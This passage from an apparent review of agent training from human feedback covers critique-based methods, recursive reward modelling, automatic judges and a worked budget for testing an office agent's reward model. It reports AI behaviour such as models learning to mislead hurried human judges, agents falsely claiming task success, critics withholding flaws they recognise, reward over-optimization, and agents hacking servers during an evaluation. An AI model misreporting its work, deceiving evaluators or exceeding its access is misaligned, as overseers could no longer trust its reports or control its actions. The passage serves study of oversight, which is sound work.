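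Their first remedy, *self-distillation*, trains the model to give its revised answer in response to the original question. It weights each revised answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight revised answers are. The first answers' average reward is 0.25, so each revised answer has an advantage of 0.75. If the revised answers were compared with their own average of 1, each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

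In theory, the training should also use importance weighting, because the model wrote the revised answers after seeing the critique. But the weights become extreme for long answers. If each of 300 tokens (word fragments) is 2% less likely without the critique, the whole answer is about 430 times less likely. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better without the weighting, although leaving it out introduces some bias.

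Their other remedy, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, in addition to the usual training on rewards. This helps most when success is rare. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets only one informative reward from them, but a critique for every failure. Once in use, the trained model can also criticise and revise its own answers, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

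| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Two-turn training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench, score out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems, and modest elsewhere. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critiques matters. Some of that content may be knowledge from the larger model that the smaller one lacked.

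The results in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) support training agents to predict critiques. Language-model agents trained on critiques as well as an expert's actions did better in all eight settings than agents trained on the actions alone, by 8.4% on average. Agents trained on critiques of their mistakes, but never on the corrected actions, also did better than agents trained only on the corrected actions.

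### Pooling failed attempts

Many language-model developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. When every answer fails, all the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to get a training signal from groups in which every answer fails. Its method, GOLF, has the model read all its failed answers to a question together with their critiques, then write a new group of answers. If the original group contained no success and the new one does, a successful new answer replaces one of the failures. With eight answers, the group's average reward rises from 0 to 0.125. The successful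 answer then has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125, so the model can learn from the group. The model also trains on the revision task itself, which should improve later refinements.

Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with other uses of the same judge model on open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing, using average scores over six measures.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
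|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Reward from comparisons with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Reward from a rubric-guided mark | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Comparison reward plus critiques of single answers | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Critiques of single answers added one point for one model and nothing for the other. Pooling the critiques and failed attempts helped much more. Removing the critiques from GOLF lowered its performance on these tasks by 18.9%, and removing the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%. On mathematics, where the critic could see the correct answer, the other attempts mattered slightly more than the critiques.

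There is some reason to doubt the ten-point lead on Llama. Nearly half of it comes from one measure, a chat win rate corrected for length, on which GOLF scored 69.7% and the comparison reward alone scored 43.2%. Yet when Huang and colleagues describe how scores changed during training, they report that GOLF improved by only 12.7% on this benchmark. The two-point lead on Qwen is probably a better guide. Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF matched the comparison reward's final scores in about 2.2 times fewer training steps, but each step includes generating a second group of answers, so the reduction in computation is smaller.

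Both groups also found that imitating successful refinements, as ILF does, worked less well than reinforcement learning that also used the failures.

### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Written feedback can also improve an agent without changing its weights. *GEPA* (2025) introduces a prompt optimizer in which a language model reads records of the agent's attempts, explains what went wrong, and rewrites the agent's prompt to include general rules for doing better. The optimizer keeps several candidate prompts, including ones that do best on only some of the examples, and builds new candidates from them.

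Across six tasks, this method beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. A developer can also read the resulting rules and delete a bad one, which is impossible with a change to the weights.

Prompts can't supply every skill, however. Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, another method that works only on text. It scored 8.25 out of 10 on a story-writing benchmark, close to the 8.40 and 8.80 of their own methods, but it left accuracy on Knights and Knaves unchanged at 5.5%. Perhaps an 8-billion-parameter model can write a good story when a prompt describes what one contains, but can't become good at logic that way. The result doesn't contradict *GEPA*, because it comes from a different optimizer and a small model.

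### Agents that act in an environment

A robot or game-playing agent usually can't read a critique and revise its movements, so researchers have to translate the critique into a form the agent's policy can learn from.

Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, had GPT-4 read descriptions of the agent's play, 20 steps at a time, and list the steps that helped with the task. They trained a much smaller model to make the same judgments. They then had the agent play further, used the small model to pick out its useful actions, and trained the agent to imitate them.

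In ALFWorld, a simulated kitchen described in text, this raised the share of completed tasks from 62.6% to 64.1%. After one round of practice in the test environments, with no new demonstrations, the share rose to 74.6%. When GPT-4 instead named the action to take, with the same limit on how much it could write, the agent completed only 56.0% of tasks. This supports the 2018 agenda's assumption that judging behaviour is often easier than producing it. But the method keeps only a yes or no from each judgment, so the small model is close to a reward model.

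In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the feedback as text. They start with a few expert demonstrations and many of mixed quality. A program labels every action with a short text about the progress of the task, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict this text from the situation and the action, and then stays fixed.

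The policy imitates the expert, with an extra penalty if the captioner gives the expert's label a lower probability after the policy's action than after the expert's. If a one-word label has a probability of 0.8 after the expert's action and 0.4 after the policy's, the penalty is log(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.69. If the probability after the policy's action is above 0.8, the penalty is zero. The policy therefore gains nothing by raising the probability above the expert's level, which should limit exploitation of the frozen captioner.

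In a task where a robot pushes two blocks to their targets, written feedback raised the success rate to 47.2%, from 34.4% with plain imitation. Reducing the labels to a single reward gave 38.8%, and replacing the sentences with a category for each of the three parts gave 40.4%. On Box-Close, where a robot arm puts a lid on a box, the categories did about as well as the sentences (82.0% and 80.4%). Some of the benefit therefore comes from separating the three kinds of information, which doesn't require language.

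### Critique or reward model

Direct correction lets an agent use a critique's specific advice instead of finding the same change by trial and error. In its pure form, it also gives the policy no learned score to exploit. ILF does use a score to choose among five refinements, but the formula for best-of-n sampling gives a KL divergence of only about 0.8 nats for this step. Newer methods offer less protection against exploitation. On open-ended tasks, GOLF gets its rewards from a judge model, which the policy can exploit.

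Unlike a refinement, which corrects one output, a reward model can grade any number of later outputs and compare versions of an agent. After an agent learns from a refinement, the developer still doesn't know how good its next output is. The reward model has this advantage only while it stays accurate, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds to the evidence that keeping it accurate requires updating it during training.

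Rubric-guided marks and critiques of single answers performed almost equally in Huang and colleagues' results, which therefore give no reason to prefer one route on performance alone. Neither condition used a reward model trained on an expert's critiques, so that comparison remains to be made.

### Ambiguous, mistaken and ignored critiques

Direct correction depends on the model understanding the critique and acting on it. In the ILF experiment, evaluators judged that the selected refinements fixed the critique's most important point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model did not see the critique. ILF trains on the best of five refinements even if none of them is good, so perhaps four in ten of its training examples left the main complaint unresolved.

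Vague critiques probably made this worse. In earlier work, Scheurer and colleagues had written the critiques themselves and often stated what the new summary should include. ILF beat the model that wrote the original summaries when it used 100 of those critiques, but did worse than that model with 100 of the more varied critiques from hired annotators. The researchers suspect that the difference in feedback explains much of the gap in results.

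Yang and colleagues measured the cost of unclear and mistaken feedback separately on Box-Close.

| Labels used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Accurate and concise | 80.4% |
| Accurate but wordy and varied | 68.0% |
| Written by o4-mini, a general-purpose model | 55.2% |
| Accurate labels, shuffled so that they describe the wrong actions | 55.6% |

Wordiness removed about half the benefit, and inaccuracy removed nearly all of it. o4-mini's labels read plausibly, but their advice on movement matched the program's only 18.8% of the time. These averages come from five training runs that varied widely. The differences were much smaller with a different type of policy, and o4-mini's labels came out slightly ahead when Yang and colleagues used a larger captioner.

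A model may also ignore a critique that is clear and correct. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 to remove specific words from a sentence. The version with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the version with 6.7 billion did so only 8.2% of the time. Small models have since become better at using feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that feedback raised the share of problems fixed in naturalistic data from 26% to 53% for a small model and from 70% to 89% for a large one. Still, *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that even strong models resist feedback. The study ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the difficulty of the reasoning as causes, and changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

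Feedback can even make a mistake more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, the models wrote that exact call on 19% of test items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call available to copy, whatever the error message said. Refinement prompts also contain the failed output, so a weak model may copy it instead of correcting it.

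The opposite danger is that a model follows a mistaken critique too faithfully. ILF risks this because it selects the refinement that best follows the critique, even if the critique is wrong. Self-distillation and GOLF are safer where a program checks the answer, since a wrong refinement earns no reward. Feedback modelling lacks this protection because the model learns to predict every critique, including mistaken ones. Protection is also weaker when one model supplies both the critique and the reward, as in GOLF's open-ended tasks, because the same misunderstanding can affect both.

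## Helping people judge work they cannot assess alone

When one model supplies both the critique and the reward, someone else has to notice its mistakes. Online, off-policy and written feedback all rely on a person to do this, but Leike and colleagues list several kinds of work where people may be unable to. The work may be very technical, such as machine code, or very complex, such as a corporate network or a folded protein. Its effects may also take years to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

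### Recursive reward modelling

For such work, the agenda proposes training a series of agents, each helping people judge the next one's work. People train the first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a task they can judge unaided. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate what agent Aₖ has done, and the user's judgments train the reward model for Aₖ. Agent Aₖ₋₁ might find background information, summarise a large amount of data, or solve a smaller problem that the user gives it.

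Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge a draft, the user would have to read the whole book, which takes far too long for the number of judgments that training requires. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user would then score the novel using their reports. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so they can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling.

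The assistant's job must always be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge, so the agenda has to assume that evaluating work is easier than doing it. If checking work were as hard as producing it, the assistant would have to be as capable as the agent it was checking, and the series could not continue.

The user also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel plagiarises another book, for instance, nothing in the reward discourages plagiarism. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, which barely covered accuracy, probably failed for this reason. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. This should catch some oversights, but the second agent must first learn what matters to the user, which is what the reward model was supposed to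 learn.

### Whether errors accumulate

The agenda leaves open whether a mistake by one agent leads to larger mistakes in the next. Suppose there are five levels, and each independently keeps 95% of judgments correct. The share still correct after all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. After ten levels, it is about 60%.

Accuracy is much higher if later levels correct earlier ones. If each level also repairs half of the errors it inherits, about 91% of judgments are correct after five levels, and the share never falls below 90% however many levels follow. Leike and colleagues hope to get a similar effect by using several assistants at once or by training agents to look for mistakes. They argue that if the error stays bounded, one can show that the whole series is aligned by an argument like mathematical induction, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent makes it possible to align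 the next.

The calculation treats errors as random, which is probably too optimistic. An agent in training is rewarded for whatever its judges overrate, so its work will tend to concentrate in the 5% of cases that they get wrong. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since Leike and colleagues say the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one another, and copies are likely to overlook the same things.

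### Iterated amplification and the forum discussion

In the comments on Vika's announcement of the agenda, Wei Dai asked whether any of this was new. Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't produce an independent alternative.

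Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure how the two were related. His team had understood Christiano's proposal, *iterated amplification*, as training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, for example, such a model would split the question into how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long pineapples are stored, then combine the answers. Recursive reward modelling instead divides up the evaluation of the work, so nobody has to spell out their reasoning in this way and the agent can use any method to do the work.

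Christiano answered that iterated amplification is a more general framework with two alternating steps. *Amplification* makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and using the agent on each piece. *Distillation* trains a new, efficient agent with the amplified system as its expert. The hope is that both steps preserve alignment. He thought recursive reward modelling fitted this framework, although Leike's team had arrived at it mostly independently. In these terms, a user with assistants is the amplified system, and training the next agent on their judgments is the distillation. Christiano also expected one of the two steps to contain almost all the difficulty, so dividing the problem this way may not make it much easier.

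Another commenter couldn't follow the agenda's comparison with mathematical logic. Ordinary reward modelling resembles the question "Is there a plan x that passes the test?" Adding an assistant changes the question to "Is there a plan x that withstands every objection y?" Leike explained this with two agents, one that proposes a plan and another that names the plan's largest weakness. A person then decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, without having to find it themselves.

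Christiano called the comparison loose because training doesn't find the best possible plan or objection. In practice, a flawed plan passes whenever the critic misses the flaw.

*Debate*, a related proposal, has two agents argue about a question in front of a human judge. It relies on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying. Christiano reported that he and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, expected that it and iterated amplification would either both work or both fail.

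In all of these schemes, a person still has to decide how far to trust the help. When Dai raised the worry that human judges are unreliable, Leike replied that people must at least recognise when they cannot judge something well, and then ask for more help or defer to another process. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that people will do this.

### Early tests on books, summaries and code

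In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a simple form of the idea on whole novels. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers could judge the results quickly without having read the books. The final summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Errors can also accumulate, because a labeler who compares a summary with the summaries it was made from can't notice a detail that those have already dropped.

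*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by language models help people find flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were also better at criticising their own work, as the recursive scheme requires. However, the researchers also found signs that models can recognise flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

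In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic model to review code. For code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which supports keeping a person involved.

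*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models with ordinary RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs, even though nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. The problem lay in the judges' mistakes, so collecting more of the same hurried judgments wouldn't have fixed it.

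All four experiments used models that are now several generations old. Today's critics should find more flaws, but the flaws in current agents' work are also harder to find. Researchers have to measure again, for each new task, whether critics or agents are improving faster.

### Why long action sequences are hard to judge

This problem already arises with agents that operate computers, whose attempts at a task can run to hundreds of actions. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) employed people to label every step of attempts at 305 such tasks. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Experienced reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to give complete feedback until they had labelled the whole attempt themselves. A reliable judgment therefore required two people to each work through the entire attempt.

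Length is only part of what makes a computer use agent's work hard to judge. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, note that the decisive failure may be visible in only one screenshot, partway through the task. People can also disagree about what counts as success. If an agent is asked to book a table through one site and books it through another, some users will be satisfied and others won't. An agent may do everything right and still fail because a website requires a password it doesn't have. Rosset and colleagues therefore give two verdicts, one on how well the agent worked and one on whether the user got the result they wanted.

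The final result also doesn't always show what happened along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally completed every part of a task but spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions. As a more serious example, the paper cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company's servers during an evaluation.

A program that checks the final state takes little compute and is hard to fool, but it tends to be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such checks with expert labels on attempts at web tasks and found that the checks recognised only 56% of the successes. One check rejected an answer that named the right national park because the name came inside a full sentence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited another benchmark's checks by hand and found no failures marked as successes, but two annotators found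 37 and 35 successes marked as failures. In one of these, the agent had used typed commands instead of the mouse. An agent trained on such checks would learn to avoid methods that work.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Developers increasingly use language models to judge agents, because rules are too rigid and people are too slow. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges on 1,302 attempts that experts had labelled. None had a *precision* above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge called successful were failures. Where two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

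The judges often relied on the agent's own account. In one case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described it as purchased. Judges were even worse at detecting unwanted side effects. Experts agreed with only about 7% of those that one judge, GPT-4o mini, reported. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns of other weaknesses, such as favouring longer attempts and overlooking calls to tools that don't exist.

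Later results are better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts at smartphone tasks and found that judges agreed with the human verdict on 76% to 91% of them, depending on the model and method. Pairs of people agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A simple judge given screenshots sampled evenly from the whole attempt did about as well as more elaborate designs, or better.

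These figures are not directly comparable, because precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 45 successes and 5 failures, so its precision is 90%. If the agent succeeds in only 10 attempts, the judge accepts 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of its positive verdicts are wrong. The agents that Lù and colleagues studied failed most of their tasks, whereas 53% of the smartphone attempts succeeded. For the same reason, a judge that looks accurate on a skilled agent may give very noisy rewards to an unskilled one.

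The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built is more careful. It writes a rubric before it sees the attempt, so that the criteria can't be tailored to what the agent did. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, compares them with the agent's claims and makes a separate search for side effects. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

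kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 80% of attempts but would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. On 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, the verifier's kappa with them was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. The verifier wrongly accepted 8% of failures, compared with 26% to 28% for two older methods running on the same language model, but it also rejected 31% of real successes.

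Rosset and colleagues then asked how much of this work an AI agent could do. A human expert had needed three weeks and 32 rounds of experiments to reach a kappa of about 0.7 on the team's own data. An agent that started without the expert's instructions took about a day and levelled off at around 0.55. It made cautious changes and missed the structural ideas that had helped most. But when it started from the expert's best version, it found further improvements. Agents can therefore already help to refine a judge, which is a small step towards what the 2018 agenda proposed.

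### Questions on which judges still fall short

A verdict on the whole attempt can hide large differences between questions. For each step, *OSWorld-Pro* asks which part of the task the agent is working on, whether that part is feasible, and whether the step makes progress on it or completes it. The table compares a second human annotator with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The score averages performance on "yes" and "no" cases, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

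| Question | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which part is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that part feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the part? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model nearly matches people at recognising finished work but is much worse at recognising impossible requests. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the model marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% with the most reasoning. In training, an agent that correctly reports that something can't be done might therefore be penalised for giving up. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or less than a dollar each, for work that takes a person at least five hours.

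Some of the remaining disagreement comes from cases that people also find hard. *ScopeBench* (2026) compared a judge with five human annotators on whether agents had stayed within the limits set for them. On the 68 of 100 attempts where all five people agreed, the judge's verdict differed from theirs only once. Eight of its nine false alarms were on attempts that one or two of the people had also flagged. Published agreement rates sometimes leave such cases out. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that its safety judge matched people 96% of the time, excluding the six of 216 attempts on which two annotators disagreed. Counting all six against the judge would lower the figure only to about 94%, but the exclusion would have a much larger effect on a task where people often disagree.

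### Using the judges as rewards

A judge good enough to compare agents may still be a poor source of reward. In the smartphone study, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent with four different rewards. Three came from the simple judge running on different language models, and the fourth from a program that checks the final state.

| Source of reward | Agreement with people | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
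|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The top two rows differ by 2.4 points in agreement and by 9 points in the agent's success. This comparison favours the checking program, because that program also measured the final success rates. The order of the three language models is better evidence that accuracy matters, though three is a small sample.

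GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Qwen more often accepted failures, for example by overlooking that the user had asked for the *nearest* car park. Accepting a failure rewards the agent for it, so one would expect this to do more damage than rejecting a success. The results give some support for this, but the two agents performed equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and the researchers treat the difference as only suggestive.

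### Showing people the judge's reasoning

An automatic judge can direct people's attention rather than replace them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had two language models from different companies label 150 attempts, mainly to find out whether recorded failures were the agent's fault. The models disagreed on 74, and people then reviewed all of these plus a sample of 30 on which the models agreed. This saved less than a third of the work, but the sample was important because it could reveal mistakes the models shared.

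Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge each attempt alone, then showed them the verifier's verdict, scores and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, and their agreement with the verifier (kappa) rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had identified failures the annotators missed. That is plausible, because a failure visible in only one of hundreds of screenshots is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone points it out. If so, the process matches what Leike described in 2018, in which one agent points out a weakness and a person checks it.

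But the experiment measures agreement with the verifier, which would also rise if the annotators simply deferred to a confident explanation. Expert labels alone can't resolve this. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful, they judged 8 to be failures under their own guidelines. To tell whether the verifier helps annotators or only persuades them, researchers would need attempts whose outcome is known for certain, including some that the verifier misjudges.

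## Choosing a mix of feedback and testing the reward model

A team building a reward model can collect only a limited amount of human judgment. It has to divide this among online, off-policy and natural-language feedback, and keep some back to test whether the reward model works.

### What each kind of feedback offers

| | Online | Off-policy | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can teach | Which of the agent's current behaviours are better, including loopholes it has begun to exploit | Which outcomes to avoid, before the agent has caused any | The reasons for a judgment, and criteria that apply to many outputs |
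| Human time per judgment | About 5 seconds for a pair of game clips, minutes for text, hours for a long computer task | About 50 seconds for an imagined clip, or 15 minutes if the cost includes exploring to build the environment model | Perhaps 15 minutes for a critique of a short story |
| Coverage gap | Anything the agent hasn't done yet, including most rare failures | Dangers that nobody thought of or that the generator can't depict | Qualities that the critique or rubric doesn't mention |
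| How its reward model degenerates | The agent over-optimizes it between updates, or it picks up the judges' bad habits, such as a liking for flattery | It learns from scenes that couldn't happen, or learns to favour refusing everything | The agent gets credit for criteria it only partly meets, or earns near-maximum scores that no longer separate its outputs |
| Evidence | Human judges, both in Atari games and with language models | Mostly simulated users in simple tasks, with human judges in a driving game and a 3D arena | Language models, usually with a stronger model as the expert, and some human critiques of summaries |

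The main argument for combining the three kinds of feedback is that each misses different problems. Online feedback, for example, can reveal an everyday weakness that nobody thought to write a scenario about.

None of these experiments compared all three kinds of feedback using the same amount of human time for each, so any division of that time among them is partly guesswork.

### A budget for an office agent

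The numbers in this plan are illustrative. A company is training an agent to answer emails, book meetings and file documents in a simulated office. It has 500 hours of staff time, enough for 10,000 judgments at three minutes each. A judgment is either a verdict on one episode or a comparison of two. A written critique takes 15 minutes, as long as five judgments. The agent sends a confidential document to someone outside the company once in every 5,000 episodes.

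If the team spent all 10,000 judgments on random episodes, it would expect to see two leaks and have a 14% chance of seeing none. Showing with 95% confidence that leaks are rarer than one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 episodes without a leak, more than the whole budget. The team therefore has to produce examples of leaks deliberately.

| Use of judgments | Ordinary plan | Experts are scarce | No leak is acceptable |
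|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | 3,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Online updates | 2,400 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Invented or searched-for failures | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| Written critiques, at five judgments each | 1,200 | 400 | 500 |
| Held-out checks | 1,900 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary plan, the 3,000 initial labels compare attempts by the untrained agent. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels, and 3,000 is comfortably above that. By Aouad and colleagues' proposed rule, doubling the batch to 6,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 4%.

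The online updates use six batches of 400 comparisons, and each batch compares the agent's latest attempts. The team can pick these attempts at random, since more sophisticated selection methods have had mixed results.

The 1,500 judgments on failures cover 750 pairs of logs. In one log of each pair, the agent leaks a document. In the other, which is nearly identical, sending the document is fine, for instance because the recipient is the company's own lawyer. The team can invent some pairs and find others by searching for situations where a less careful version of the agent leaks a document. Without the harmless logs, the reward model might learn to reject every email with an attachment.

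Leaks are far more common in this data than in real use, so the reward model will tend to overestimate their probability. If the team also uses the model to block actions, it should use ordinary episodes to measure how often a given threshold would block harmless work.

The team can get critiques of 240 episodes, which is too few to fine-tune a reward model on. Ye and Benton started their smallest fine-tuning runs with 3,000 graded outputs, equivalent to 15,000 judgments at five judgments per output. The team should instead turn the critiques into written criteria and put them in the reward model's prompt.

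The held-out checks consist of 300 paired leak cases, ten checks of 100 episodes during training, and 600 judgments for a final test on a newly trained agent.

Now suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 judgments can come from experts, such as the company's lawyers. Other staff can compare ordinary attempts and label most of the leak cases. The experts should spend 400 judgments' worth of their time on 80 critiques, 500 on held-out checks, and 100 on leak cases about which the staff disagree. The checks get the largest share because staff who can't recognise a legal mistake won't notice if the agent learns to make mistakes that look right. With five expert checks instead of sixteen, the team should also train the agent less hard between updates.

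A team this short of experts could skip the reward model and use the critiques to rewrite the agent's prompt. Ye and Benton tried this with budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert judgments. It closed 25% of the performance gap on experiment plans and none of it on short stories, so it is worth a quick trial but is not a safe replacement for the reward model.

If no leak is acceptable, more of the judgments go to failures instead of ordinary work, which will probably make the agent somewhat less useful. Half of the 2,000 held-out judgments go to paired cases, which provide 500 leaks for testing. If the reward model detects all 500, its miss rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. If it is then used to block leaks from an agent that attempts one every 5,000 episodes, it would let one through less than once in about 830,000 episodes. At 1,000 episodes a day, that could still mean a leak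 every two or three years. This calculation assumes that real leaks resemble the test cases.

More judgments would lower this figure, but never to zero. The company should therefore also require a person to approve any document before the agent sends it outside the company. If 1% of episodes involve such a document, this would require ten approvals a day.

### Accuracy on the agent's current outputs

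The held-out judgments can be used for several tests. The tests that need the fewest resources are best run first, so that a bad reward model fails before the team wastes a training run on it.

The test that takes the least work is to check how often the reward model agrees with people about the agent's current output. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on the old data is a poor substitute.

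Each new batch of online comparisons can be used to test the current reward model before it trains on them, which requires no extra judgments. If the model correctly predicts 300 of the 400 answers in a batch, its accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of about four points either way. A fall to 72% in the next batch could easily be chance, but a fall to 65% would be a warning.

Some decline in accuracy is normal because good attempts are harder to tell apart than bad ones. A second person can judge 100 of the same pairs to check whether the reward model is at fault. If the two people agree on only 68% of them, a reward model with 65% accuracy is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

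The team should also check whether the reward model's scores are saturating. Advantage correlation is more informative, but it needs about 1,000 expert judgments, more than half of those set aside for checks in the ordinary plan.

### Recognising known unsafe outcomes

A batch of 400 comparisons shows 800 ordinary episodes, and there is an 85% chance that none of them contains a leak. A reward model can therefore pass the accuracy test without being able to recognise a leak. The paired cases test this ability by measuring how many leaks the model marks as unacceptable and how many harmless twins it wrongly rejects.

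The team should also count how many bad outcomes the model scores as *good*. Reddy and colleagues tested for reward hacking this way in their navigation task, measuring the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. An agent may cause a leak by accident if the model scores leaks as neutral, but it will learn to cause them deliberately if the model scores them as good.

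If the model recognises all 150 leaks in the ordinary plan's test, its miss rate is below 2% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of leak tested. The team should therefore keep some kinds of leak out of the training data and use them for testing. For example, it might train on misaddressed emails and test on folders shared with too many people. Otherwise, a perfect result may only mean that the test cases were close copies of the training cases.

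A reward model that fails needs more examples of failure. To decide when it has enough, Reddy and colleagues suggest looking at the cases the model is most uncertain about. As long as people find these cases easy, the model can still learn from them. Once people find them ambiguous too, more labels of that sort will add little.

### Expert checks and a stopping rule

A reward model that passes both tests can still fail later, as training changes the agent. Ye and Benton found that over-optimization could begin at quite different points in different runs, so a team can't choose a safe number of training steps in advance. In their rubric experiments, they stopped to update the reward model whenever the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the previous checkpoint.

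Suppose experts score the office agent's episodes out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.1. If the team stops whenever the average falls by 2.1 points, an agent whose quality hasn't changed will trigger the rule in about one check out of six. This rate is acceptable because a false alarm only means collecting the next batch of feedback early, while over-optimization is hard to undo.

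However, comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can miss a slow decline. An agent that loses 1.5 points in each interval might never trigger the rule, yet it would lose 15 points over ten intervals. The team can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far.

Ye and Benton added the judgments from these checks to the pool they used to build and compare later grading prompts. The office team can reuse its checks too, as long as it doesn't then treat the same episodes as unseen test data. It should also repeat the leak test after every update, because training on new comparisons of ordinary work could make the reward model worse at recognising leaks.

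### Retraining an agent from scratch

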